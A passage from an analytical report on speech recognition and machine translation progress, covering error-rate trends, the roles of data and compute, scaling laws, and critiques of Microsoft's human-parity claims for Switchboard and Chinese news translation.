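Speech recognition improved faster from about 2013 to 2017 than in the years just before. The best error rate on Switchboard was halving every three to four years, after barely improving since 2004. CallHome shows a similar acceleration, and the acceleration appears on a logarithmic scale with or without a floor. The pace dropped after 2017, at least partly because little room for improvement remained on Switchboard.

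The evidence that this was faster than any earlier period is much weaker. On the EARS progress test, Gaussian-mixture systems improved between 2003 and 2004 with a halving time of 2.7 years, though that estimate covers only one year. The record looks more like two fast periods with a slow one between them than like steady progress that neural networks suddenly accelerated.

### Whether machine translation sped up

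The translation scores can't show whether the pace changed, because no series has enough results both before and after the switch from phrase-based to neural methods. The WMT 2014 sets have just one phrase-based score in each direction, which isn't enough to calculate a slope. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points, so it would exclude the first neural results.

BLEU also has no halving time, because it doesn't count errors. The best that anyone can do is compare points per year, and the ranges overlap:

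| Series | Years | BLEU points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Best WMT entries, seven pairs, raw | 2007 to 2012 | 0.4 |
| Best WMT entries, seven pairs, corrected for difficulty | 2007 to 2012 | 2.7 |
| NIST progress test, average of ten entries | 2008 to 2009 | 1.5 |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 2014 to 2018 | 2.2 |
| WMT 2014, English to German | 2014 to 2018 | 3.6 |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 2018 to 2020 | 0.4 |

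The correction for difficulty probably overstates progress before 2012. Leaving out the doubtful gain from back-translation lowers the German rate to 2.6 points a year. The language pairs and references also differ, so even a clear gap between the rows would not prove much.

Google's 2016 human ratings are better evidence for a jump. Its neural system closed about three-fifths of the gap to human translations in one step, which is hard to explain as a scoring artefact. No one knows whether translation then kept improving faster than it had under phrase-based systems. Finding out would require rerunning surviving systems from both periods on the same new texts and having the same people judge the results.

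## Separating better methods from more data and computing power

The best error rate on Switchboard halved every three to four years between 2013 and 2017, after barely changing since 2004. A plot of error rates over time can't separate the effect of a better method, most obviously deep networks, from that of a larger training set or more computing power. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, name three inputs to progress in AI: better algorithms, more data, and more computing power for training, which researchers call "compute".

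Training sets have grown. According to *New Features in the CU-HTK System*, Cambridge trained its record-setting 2000 system on 265 hours of speech. Woodland and Povey, who helped build it, knew of no larger application of discriminative training, a computationally demanding procedure that trains a recogniser to score the correct transcript above its closest alternatives. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained OpenAI's Whisper on 680,000 hours, about 2,600 times as much, which is a doubling roughly every two years. In translation, Edunov's group used more than 200 million German sentences in 2018, and Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, used 2.2 billion sentence pairs from the web.

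### Changing one input at a time

The cleanest test of a new method keeps the data and compute fixed. Microsoft's 2011 comparison came close by replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network and leaving most of the recogniser unchanged. Researchers can measure the effect of data by keeping the method fixed and enlarging the training set. They can also set a target score and compare how much compute the old and new methods need to reach it.

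Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, suggests another approach, which is to obtain old programs and run them on modern hardware. Hernandez and Brown describe a case where this worked well. Mixed-integer solvers are programs for planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, and their makers sell them in distinct releases. On 1,892 such problems, with the hardware held fixed, the software became twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years. That compounds to a speed-up of several hundred thousand times, compared with about 1,500 times from better chips over the same period. (The head of a solver company designed the benchmark, so he had a reason to want a large number.)

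Speech recognisers are harder to rerun because they learn from data. Someone who revives a system from 2000 has to decide whether to retrain it on today's recordings, and the answer may depend on that choice. Suppose the four possible combinations gave these error rates:

| | Small training set | Large training set |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20% | 16% |
| New method | 18% | 8% |

Suppose a new method and a larger training set together produce an improvement of 12 points. If the larger training set came first, data gets credit for 4 points and the method for 8. If the new method came first, it gets 2 points and data gets 10. Both splits are valid because the new method is mainly better at using a lot of data, so much of the improvement needs both. Deep networks probably behave somewhat like this, since IBM's Gaussian systems stopped benefiting from finer distinctions between sounds long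 before its networks did.

Grace estimated that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware in several fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. She could not make the same estimate for speech and translation because she had only scores for them.

### Moore's extrapolation from training hours

Lori Lamel, Jean-Luc Gauvain and Gilles Adda made the first good measurements of how data affects speech recognition by training recognisers for broadcast news on different numbers of hours of audio. In 2003 the speech researcher Roger Moore reprinted their results and extended the trend in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*.

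In the experiment from 2000, the training transcripts came from an automatic recogniser. Going from 8 to 140 hours cut the WER from 26.4% to 21.0%, and each doubling removed about 1.3 points. WER therefore fell in a straight line as the hours grew exponentially:

$$\text{WER} = a - b \log_2 H$$

Here $H$ is the number of hours, $a$ is the error rate after one hour, and $b$ is the number of points that each doubling of $H$ removes. The formula is a useful summary of the measured range, but it can't hold indefinitely, because with enough hours it gives an error rate of zero and then a negative one.

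It was already failing in the 2002 experiment, at least for the systems trained on human transcripts:

| Hours of training speech | WER | Points removed per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.1% | – |
| 1 | 33.3% | 8.5 |
| 33 | 20.7% | 2.5 |
| 67 | 19.1% | 1.6 |
| 123 | 18.0% | 1.3 |

Moore extended the lines until they reached zero. This gave 3 million to 10 million hours for the 2000 results and 600,000 to 800,000 hours for the 2002 results. Grace later merged these into one range, 600,000 to 10 million hours, which hides the gap between 800,000 and 3 million.

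The extrapolation depends heavily on which results the line goes through. A line through the 1-hour and 123-hour results reaches zero at about 35,000 hours. A line through the 33-hour and 123-hour results reaches it at about 790,000 hours, which is more than twenty times as many and close to the top of Moore's lower range. The second, flatter line is the better guide because the returns from more data were shrinking.

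Moore estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech. By his lines, recognisers trained on that much speech would still have a WER of 10% to 20%, and reaching zero would take between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. He concluded that more recordings would not be enough and that the field needed methods that learned more from each hour, which would make the lines steeper.

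### Whisper's training hours and remaining errors

Whisper can be used to check the extrapolation because its 680,000 hours of training data fall inside Moore's lower range. About 438,000 of those hours are English speech with English transcripts, about 117,000 are in other languages, and 125,000 pair foreign speech with English translations. Radford and colleagues used a standard Transformer so that any gains would come from the data rather than a new design.

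Their best model, Whisper large-v2, still made plenty of errors:

| Test | Speech | WER |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 2.7% |
| WSJ | Newspaper articles read aloud | 3.9% |
| TED-LIUM | Talks | 4.0% |
| Switchboard | Calls between strangers | 13.8% |
| AMI, headsets | Meetings | 16.9% |
| CallHome | Calls between friends and relatives | 17.6% |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties | 25.5% |
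| AMI, distant microphone | Meetings | 36.4% |

Moore's lines described broadcast news, which none of these tests uses, and Whisper received no training examples from the tests' own collections. A system trained on 680,000 hours of carefully transcribed news would surely do better on news. But Whisper still made errors even on clearly read audiobooks, so the straight line very likely bends well before reaching zero.

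OpenAI's training data also reached Moore's upper range in 2023. The *Whisper* model card lists the training data for large-v3 as 1 million hours of audio with transcripts from the web and 4 million hours transcribed by large-v2. Large-v3 made 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2, with almost the same architecture. This is a modest improvement for more than seven times as much audio, though the 4 million hours are less useful than their number suggests because the transcripts contain large-v2's mistakes.

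Hours of web audio also differ from the hours Lamel's group used. Speech recognisers produced many of the transcripts on the web, and Radford and colleagues wrote filters to remove these, using signs such as text with no commas or text all in capitals. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review of the field, describes large and varied data as a powerful substitute for carefully prepared datasets and complicated training objectives. Whisper supports this, but part of the work moved from transcribing to filtering, which a count of hours does not measure.

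### Predicting an error rate with a floor

Radford and colleagues also trained a medium-sized Whisper, with 769 million weights, on portions of the data. These results suit a different formula, a power law with a floor:

$$E(H) = F + A \left(\frac{H_0}{H}\right)^{p}$$

$E(H)$ is the error rate after $H$ hours of training data. $F$ is the irreducible error, which remains however much data the system gets. $H_0$ is the size of the smallest training set, here 3,405 hours, and $A$ is the removable error at that size. The exponent $p$ sets how quickly the removable error shrinks as $H$ grows.

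Three results are enough to find the unknowns. The WER was 30.5% with 3,405 hours, 14.4% with about four times as much and 10.9% with four times as much again. A power law removes the same proportion of the removable error at each quadrupling, so

$$\frac{30.5 - F}{14.4 - F} = \frac{14.4 - F}{10.9 - F}$$

This gives $F = 9.9$. The removable error falls from 20.6 points to 4.5 and then 1.0, a factor of 4.6 each time, so $p = \ln 4.6 / \ln 4 = 1.1$. The full dataset is 12.5 times the size of the last of the three, so the removable error should shrink to $1.0 / 12.5^{1.1}$, or about 0.06 points, which gives a predicted WER of 10.0%.

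| Hours | Measured WER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | used to fit |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | used to fit |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | used to fit |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 10.0% |

Without the floor, a power law through the first and last fitted results predicts 4.3% for the full dataset. A straight line like Moore's through the same two results predicts −7%. The floor accounts for nearly all the difference.

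However, the 10% limit applies only to one size of network, trained in one way on one kind of data, and better systems have since gone below comparable levels. Large-v3 made fewer errors than large-v2, and the leaders of the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026 made about a quarter fewer than large-v3. Radford and colleagues suggested that returns diminished either because the models were too small and too briefly trained for so much data or because the gains from adding data were nearly exhausted, but they could not tell which. A new method can lower a fitted floor, just as it can lower the 4% floor assumed earlier for Switchboard.

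Error rates in other languages had more room to fall. With the same increase from 54,486 hours to the full dataset, the average WER across many languages fell from 36.4% to 29.2%, and BLEU for speech translation into English rose from 19.2 to 24.8. Comparing languages, Radford and colleagues found that WER halved for every sixteenfold increase in training data. At that rate, a language with 100 hours and a WER of 40% would need 1,600 hours to reach 20% and 25,600 to reach 10%.

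The amount of training data explained 83% of the variation between languages in speech recognition (on logarithmic scales), but only 24% in translation. One reason was mislabelled data. Welsh appeared to have 9,000 hours of translation data, more than French or Spanish, but scored only 13 BLEU. Most of the "Welsh" was English speech with English captions that the language detector had misidentified.

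### How much compute the Transformer saved

Hernandez and Brown compared how much training compute different methods needed to reach the same score. They counted floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. On the WMT 2014 translation test, the 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match the 2014 system of Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, which encoded each sentence as a single vector.

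The halving-time formula for error rates works for compute too:

$$T_C = \frac{36 \text{ months}}{\log_2 61} \approx 6 \text{ months}$$

In 2017, the Transformer needed one-ninth of the compute that Google's 2016 neural system needed, which means the requirement halved about every 4 months. In image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months.

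Translation therefore appears to have improved much faster than image recognition, but the two translation figures are not independent, because both end with the same system. A period that ends with a famous success also tends to give a short halving time. Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had received heavy investment and made large, widely recognised progress, and they counted only the final training run, leaving out earlier failed attempts.

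They still think their method underestimates progress, because it can only compare systems that reach the same score. Nobody knows how much compute a phrase-based translator would need to match the Transformer, or whether any amount would be enough. The method therefore can't measure the gain from switching from phrase-based to neural translation, which matters most for judging whether progress in translation sped up.

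Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied a wider set of systems, 103 Transformers and 127 models of other kinds. They fitted a formula to all of them and estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 20,000 in nine years. The Transformer accounted for a factor of 7, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. They found no clear slowdown in progress after its release. The factor of 7 in language modelling is far below the 61 in translation, so the Transformer's contribution depends on the task and on what it replaced. Ho and colleagues also note that the Transformer may have a larger advantage on longer texts.

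### Compute, spending and better algorithms from 2012 to 2018

The compute used by the largest AI training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to figures that Hernandez and Brown cite. They multiplied this by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, taken from image recognition, and estimated that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times as much "effective compute" in 2018 as in 2012. They call this estimate speculative.

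If chips became twice as fast every two years, hardware contributed a factor of 8. The remaining 37,500 came from spending more money and running more chips at once. Counting doublings gives each cause a share:

| Cause | Factor, 2012 to 2018 | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 8 | 3.0 | 13% |
| More spending and more chips in parallel | 37,500 | 15.2 | 67% |
| Better algorithms | 25 | 4.6 | 20% |

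On these assumptions, two-thirds of the growth came from spending and parallel computing. The split describes the largest experiments across AI, few of which were speech recognisers or translators. Using the 61-fold gain from translation would raise the share of algorithms slightly, to about a quarter. But spending would still be important under almost any plausible figure for algorithms.

### Scaling laws for translation and speech

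Ghorbani and colleagues ran the best controlled experiment on the size of translation models. They trained 95 Transformers that differed only in size, from roughly 40 million to 1.5 billion weights, on the same 2.2 billion sentence pairs for the same number of steps.

They measured cross-entropy loss, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of the reference translation. Their formula has separate terms for the encoder and the decoder. Written with size ratios, it is

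$$L = L_\infty + \alpha\, r_e^{-p_e}\, r_d^{-p_d}$$

Here $r_e$ is the number of weights in the encoder divided by the number in a baseline model's encoder, and $r_d$ is the same ratio for the decoder. The baseline has six encoder layers and six decoder layers. Both of its ratios equal 1, so $\alpha$ is the part of its loss that a larger model could remove. The exponents $p_e$ and $p_d$ measure how much the loss falls as the encoder and decoder grow. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which exists partly because a sentence has many good translations and no model can predict with certainty which one the translator chose.

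If $p_e$ is 0.2 and $p_d$ is 0.3, doubling both halves of the model would multiply the removable loss by $2^{-0.5}$, or about 0.71. Removing half of that loss would take a model four times as large, and removing three-quarters would take one sixteen times as large. Each further halving requires quadrupling the model again, which adds far more weights than the previous quadrupling did and increases the compute per training step.

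Ghorbani and colleagues fitted the formula to models in which only the encoder or only the decoder grew, then used it to predict the loss of models in which both grew. The formula explained 99.8% of the variation in their loss, even though some of these models were larger than any used in the fit. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) applies the same formula to models that translate several languages, with the encoder and decoder growing in proportion.

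Lower loss did not always produce a higher BLEU score. Larger models improved on both measures when the test sentences were originally written in the target language. On sentences originally written in the source language, loss kept falling but BLEU stopped rising after a certain model size, so a flat BLEU score doesn't prove that extra compute had no effect. Each kind of sentence made up about half of the test in the WMT 2014 German series, so a developer who kept training larger models could see BLEU rise on only one half.

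For speech, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol published scaling laws for acoustic models in 2021. In *Analysis of Progress in Speech Recognition Models*, Miguel Peñaloza set out to fit a similar law to the published literature.

### The missing compute figures

Peñaloza collected 172 studies by his abstract's count, or 171 by the count in his methods section, covering 2016 to 2023. He wanted to relate WER to the number of weights and the training compute. When a paper did not state its compute, he planned to estimate it as

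$$\text{training time} \times \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

where utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. Most of the studies reported neither the compute nor enough of these quantities to estimate it. He gives no exact count, but the gaps were serious enough that he gave up on the scaling law and fitted straight lines of WER against publication date.

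The result is a set of calendar trends:

| Test | Studies | Months per one-point fall in WER | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, Spanish | 8 | 5 | 0.78 |
| LRS2 | 7 | 7 | 0.74 |
| AISHELL-1, Mandarin | 14 | 7 | 0.52 |
| LibriSpeech other | 48 | 10 | 0.35 |
| LibriSpeech clean | 57 | 7 | 0.20 |

These estimates give the time for the error rate to fall by one percentage point, not by half. A fall of one point every ten months can't last long on LibriSpeech other, where the average error rate was only 5.9%. The fits are also loose, and Peñaloza warns that the estimates are very uncertain.

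The last row, for LibriSpeech clean, is probably a mistake. Its printed intercept, slope and standard errors are identical to those for AISHELL-1, a Mandarin test, even though one test has 57 results and the other has 14. Someone seems to have copied the Mandarin results into the wrong row, so the 7-month figure is best ignored.

Separating the effect of better methods from that of more computing power is difficult in speech recognition because only a minority of papers report the computing power used, and those papers may not be typical.

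### How spending changes the slope

The scaling results make it possible to calculate what extra data would do to a curve if methods never changed. Suppose the removable error follows a power law with exponent $p$, and the amount of training data doubles every $T_H$ years. The removable error then halves every

$$T_E = \frac{T_H}{p}$$

Across Whisper's languages, the error rate halves with each sixteenfold increase in training data. This corresponds to $p = 0.25$ if the error rate is proportional to $D^{-p}$, where $D$ is the amount of data. If the data doubles every two years, errors halve every eight years. If laboratories start to double their data every year, errors halve every four years, so measured progress becomes twice as fast even if the methods stay the same.

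A steady curve can be just as misleading. To keep halving errors every eight years at this exponent, a laboratory that starts with 1,000 hours of recordings needs 16,000 after eight years, 256,000 after sixteen and about 4 million after twenty-four. The error rate falls in a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but each halving requires 16 times as much data as the one before. Progress would slow as soon as the laboratory ran out of money or recordings.

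Speech data doubled about every two years between Cambridge's system and Whisper. At that rate, the exponent from comparing languages implies that errors would halve in eight years, close to the average of 9.1 years on Switchboard from 2000 to 2017. The match is probably a coincidence, because the record Switchboard systems did not use Whisper's data and the exponent may not apply to one language over time. But growing data could in principle produce a trend about as fast as the one observed.

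Some of the rapid progress from 2015 to 2017 clearly came from extra computation. Part of the gain in Microsoft's 2016 system came from training and running many networks instead of one, but its recurrent language models, which were a change in method, helped more.

The effects of funding and better methods are hard to separate during the EARS years. Researchers found better ways to train and adapt Gaussian-mixture systems, but without DARPA's funding they might have found them later or not at all. Adjusting the benchmark curve for spending would therefore also remove some of the gains from those methods.

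Since about 2024, it has also been possible to raise scores by using more compute on each answer. In Tencent's 2026 comparison, thinking mode added 8.9 points to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's translation score. The model was the same in both cases, so the gain came entirely from the extra compute used before answering. Hernandez and Brown's measure would not include any of this gain, because it counts only training compute.

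## Judging claims that machines match human transcribers and translators

A claim of human parity means that a system's measured error is no higher than that of human transcribers or translators on the same test. Charts of error rates often show human performance as a horizontal line. The height of that line, and therefore the date when machines cross it, depends on whom researchers test, how long they let them work and how they score them. Microsoft claimed parity for transcribing English telephone calls in 2016 and for translating Chinese news in 2018. In both cases, other researchers made these decisions differently and reached a different conclusion.

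### Where the 4% figure came from

The 4% used earlier as a possible error floor comes from Richard Lippmann's 1997 comparison of people and machines. Speech researchers cited it for years as the human error rate on Switchboard, but when Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft looked up the source, they found that Lippmann had attributed the number to a "personal communication". Nobody can therefore check which calls people transcribed, how many people took part or how their transcripts were scored.

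The Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects and distributes recordings for speech research, left a better record when it compared different people's transcripts of the calls in NIST's 2003 test. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) reports that the transcripts differed by 4.1% to 4.5% when people worked very carefully and by 9.6% when they worked quickly. So 4% may be about right for very careful work, but it is too low for quick work.

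A human error rate is, strictly speaking, a rate of disagreement between people. In 2016 a reader of Language Log asked who had made the perfect transcript if professionals get 5.9% of the words wrong. Nobody had, because other transcribers wrote the reference transcript, and some of the "errors" counted against the professionals are mistakes in the reference.

### Microsoft's and IBM's transcribers

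In 2016 Microsoft measured human error by adding the NIST 2000 test, without comment, to the dozens of hours of recordings that a commercial vendor transcribed for it every week. One person transcribed each clip, and a second listened to it and corrected mistakes. Like the recogniser, they heard short clips from one side of a phone call at a time, which separated the speakers clearly but removed the context. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on the Switchboard part of the test and 11.3% on the CallHome part, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's recogniser.

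The difference on Switchboard is about 20 words. Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on the project, found no statistically significant difference between the transcribers and the recogniser on either part. They also mention that the humans had a small advantage, because Microsoft's researchers adjusted the format of the human transcripts by trial and error until it fitted the scoring rules.

Saon and colleagues at IBM thought a human error rate of 5.9% was rather high and ran their own measurement in 2017. Their vendor, Appen, picked people with a good record on earlier projects and taught them the conventions behind the reference transcripts. Three people transcribed all the calls independently, spending 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of audio. A fourth, more senior transcriber then checked each version, which took about two more minutes per minute of audio.

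| Transcriber | Switchboard, first pass | Switchboard, checked | CallHome, first pass | CallHome, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's first | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| IBM's second | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| IBM's third | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Microsoft's vendor | – | 5.9% | – | 11.3% |

IBM used the best checked transcriber, whose error rates were 5.1% and 6.8%, as its human baseline. Its recogniser had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so Saon and colleagues concluded that machines had not reached parity on either part of the test. The same recogniser would have beaten Microsoft's human baseline on both parts.

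The two baselines differ by less than a point on Switchboard but by 4.5 points on CallHome, or nearly 1,000 words. Much of the CallHome difference comes from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. They omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them 20 and 18 times, respectively. Xiong and colleagues suggest that transcribers may leave out words they are unsure of, or may be under pressure to work fast. IBM's transcribers could also listen to the whole conversation, which probably helped with unfamiliar names and habits of speech.

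IBM's human baseline has its own bias, because the company scored three people on the test and then picked the best. The three checked transcripts have an average error rate of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. IBM's recogniser nearly matched that average on Switchboard but was still far behind on CallHome, where even the weakest first-pass transcript, at 8.7%, was better than the machine's.

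Microsoft measured ordinary commercial transcription, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to replace a transcription service. IBM's measurement came closer to what careful people can do. Neither company measured a fixed human limit. Stolcke and Droppo point out that using more transcribers, or having them discuss their disagreements, could lower the human error rate further, and that it isn't obvious where to stop.

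The date at which machines reached parity depends heavily on the choice of human baseline. On CallHome, they reached it in 2016 by Microsoft's baseline but only in 2021 by IBM's, when Tüske and colleagues reported an error rate of 6.8%, the same as that of IBM's best transcriber. Four years earlier, Saon and colleagues had called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". On Switchboard the dates are closer together, because Microsoft's recogniser matched IBM's best transcriber at 5.1% in August 2017.

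### Familiar speakers

Saon and colleagues called the overlap between test and training speakers the biggest problem with Switchboard, because their networks were very good at memorising how particular people speak. Of the 40 speakers in the test, 36 also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. By contrast, only 15 of the 1,975 hours of speech in IBM's training set came from CallHome.

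Stolcke and Droppo tested whether Microsoft's recogniser had a low error rate on Switchboard because most of the test speakers' voices were also in its training data. Averaged by speaker, its error rate was 5.9% on the 36 speakers in the training data and 7.5% on the other four. Human transcribers, who hadn't trained on any of the voices, had error rates of 6.0% and 7.7% on the same two groups, so the four new speakers were apparently harder to understand.

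This is a clever check, but four speakers is a very small sample. Error rates on Switchboard typically varied by about three points from speaker to speaker, so the comparison could easily fail to detect a one-point advantage from familiar voices. That advantage would be larger than the gap between either company's recogniser and its human baseline. The overlap therefore makes parity on Switchboard weaker evidence about new speakers, even if it didn't lower the error rate much.

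### Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

Two transcripts can have the same error rate but very different errors. Stolcke and Droppo compared Microsoft's human and machine transcripts and found their errors surprisingly similar. Speakers who were hard for people to transcribe were usually hard for the machine too. The correlation between the two error rates was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People and the machine both made most of their mistakes on short words such as "I", "it", "and" and "the".

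The clearest difference between the recogniser and the human transcribers involved "uh" and "uh-huh". A speaker says "uh" to keep talking, and a listener says "uh-huh" to encourage the other person to go on. Across the two parts of the test, the recogniser mistook the first kind of word for the second 74 times, while the human transcribers did so nine times. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the training transcripts were inconsistent on these words because most had been made quickly. These mistakes added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

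Stolcke and Droppo also ran an informal test at a speech conference in 2017. Visitors saw the reference transcript of an utterance alongside one human and one machine transcript, and guessed which of the two the human had made. They were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than chance. Most visitors had some background in speech processing, but they read the transcripts without hearing the recordings. Microsoft's claim holds up fairly well for telephone calls and ordinary commercial transcription, since the errors were similar in kind as well as in number.

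### Human and machine error on interviews

A result for telephone calls is weak evidence about other recordings. Gref, Matthiesen and colleagues (2022), in *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews*, note that the public sometimes mistook the human error rate of 5.1% to 5.9% on Switchboard for a general one. They estimated a new rate for interviews with people who had lived through historical events. The speakers, many of them elderly, talked spontaneously and often emotionally.

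Three employees of a German history foundation each corrected the same machine transcript of ten hours of interviews. Gref and colleagues compared each version with the others and found differences of 7.8% to 9.5%, with an average of 8.7%. Ignoring capital letters and hesitation sounds lowers the average to about 7.6%, so part of the measured human error comes from spelling and scoring rules.

A recogniser adapted to such interviews had an error rate of 15.6% on recent recordings and 23.9% on an older, noisier collection. The human estimate is rough, because the three people were historians by training with no professional transcription experience, and because they all started from the same draft, so a mistake that everyone overlooked would not count. But the seven-point gap on the recent recordings is probably too large to be a product of the method. Recognisers have improved since 2022,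 so the gap has presumably narrowed.

### Microsoft's claim for Chinese news

In translation, a parity claim depends on the raters as well as the translators. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of machine and human translations. They translated the 2,001 sentences of the WMT 2017 Chinese-English test by combining several neural systems. Bilingual crowd workers then compared each translation with its source sentence, one pair at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately it conveyed the meaning.

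Microsoft's evaluation was carefully designed by the standards of the time. Microsoft used deliberately damaged translations to screen out careless workers, as Graham's group had done. Three people rated every item, and Microsoft repeated the evaluation on several samples of the test. Translations in the same group below did not differ significantly.

| Translation | Average rating | Group |
|---|---|---|
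| Microsoft's best combined system | 69.0 | 1 |
| Human translation commissioned by Microsoft | 68.5 | 1 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 | 2 |
| Sogou's system, the best at WMT 2017 | 62.3 | 3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 | 3 |
| Microsoft's online translator | 56.0 | 4 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | 4 |

People produced or corrected three of these translations, and each fell into a different group. Microsoft fairly compared its system with the best of the three. If WMT's own reference translation had been the human baseline, Sogou's system would already have reached parity in 2017, and Microsoft's would have been well above that baseline.

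Defining parity as the lack of a statistically significant difference also makes it easier to reach with a weak experiment. If raters prefer the human translation in 55% of 100 judgements, the result could easily be due to chance, so the machine counts as having reached parity. With 1,000 judgements, the same preference is strong evidence that the human translation is better. Microsoft collected at least 1,827 ratings for each system, so its sample wasn't small. But raters who can't see a difference also make parity easier to reach, and the replies to Microsoft concentrated on this problem.

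Hassan and colleagues did not claim that their result would apply to other languages or kinds of text, or that the translations were error-free. They also released their data, which made the replies possible.

### Professional raters and whole documents

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's machine translations with the human translations it had commissioned. They used only articles originally written in Chinese. Each rater judged both isolated sentences and complete articles, choosing the better of two translations or declaring a tie. One group judged adequacy against the Chinese source, while another judged fluency from the English alone.

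| Question | Unit | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Document | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Document | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The professionals showed no significant preference when judging the adequacy of single sentences, as did Microsoft's crowd workers. In the other three rows, they significantly preferred the human translation. Excluding ties, they preferred it in 86 of 189 adequacy judgements on sentences and 104 of 178 on documents.

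One of the articles, about an app for asking drivers to move their cars, shows how rating each sentence separately hid a weakness in Microsoft's system. The system also translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep names consistent. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A reader of the whole article would notice at once, but a rater who sees only one sentence has no reason to object to most of these names.

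The experiment was small, with four raters per question, and they often disagreed. It also covered only one type of text and one translation direction. But the human translation had a large advantage in fluency, which Microsoft had not asked about.

### Source texts that were already translations

About half of the source sentences in Microsoft's test were themselves translations, as in the WMT 2014 German test. They were originally English news that had been translated into Chinese, and both Microsoft's system and its human translators translated them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than original writing, so it should be easier for a machine to translate. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, confirmed that the sentences originally written in Chinese had a more varied vocabulary, by 13% on a standard measure.

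Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the commissioned human translation, Microsoft's output and Google's. They went through the articles in order and could see the sentences before and after the one they were ranking. A statistical model converted their rankings into the scores below, where higher is better.

| Texts and raters | Human | Microsoft | Google |
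|---|---|---|---|
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |
| Originally Chinese, professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 |
| Originally Chinese, non-professionals | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 |

The human translation was significantly better on texts originally written in Chinese. Microsoft's system scored slightly higher on texts originally written in English, but not significantly. The professionals saw a much wider gap between the human and machine translations than the researchers did, and only the professionals' preference for the human translation was statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, though still not very much.

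Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and found the same pattern: the crowd workers had rated the human translation significantly higher on the sentences originally written in Chinese. This is stronger evidence against the claim than the new rankings because it uses Microsoft's raters and method, while the new rankings came from only five people.

The back-translated half had a second flaw. Toral and colleagues found grammatical errors and mistranslations in both its Chinese and English versions, and suspected that inexperienced translators had written the translations or lightly corrected machine output. On that half, the machine was given easier text and compared with weaker human translations.

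### Two professional translations of the same articles

Several of the same researchers later worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They bought a second professional translation of the articles originally written in Chinese from a different vendor, which had a native English speaker edit the text. Professional raters again compared whole documents for adequacy.

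| Comparison | Preferred first | Tie | Preferred second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human translation and Microsoft's system | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Second human translation and Microsoft's system | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| First and second human translations | 64% | 9% | 27% |

The second human translation was not significantly better than the machine's, so a study that used it as the baseline and measured only adequacy would have found parity. Raters also preferred one human translation over the other more strongly than they preferred either one over the machine's.

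The editing seems to be responsible. One of the researchers classified the errors in 150 sentences without knowing which translation was which. The second human translation left out some of the meaning in 62 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine and 22 for the first human translation. The editor had apparently made the English smoother by dropping details. When each type of error was counted once per sentence, the first human translation had 129 errors, the second had 177 and the machine had 237. Both professionals made clearly fewer errors than Microsoft's system, although only one of them was distinguishable from it in the adequacy ratings.

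### Human translations at WMT

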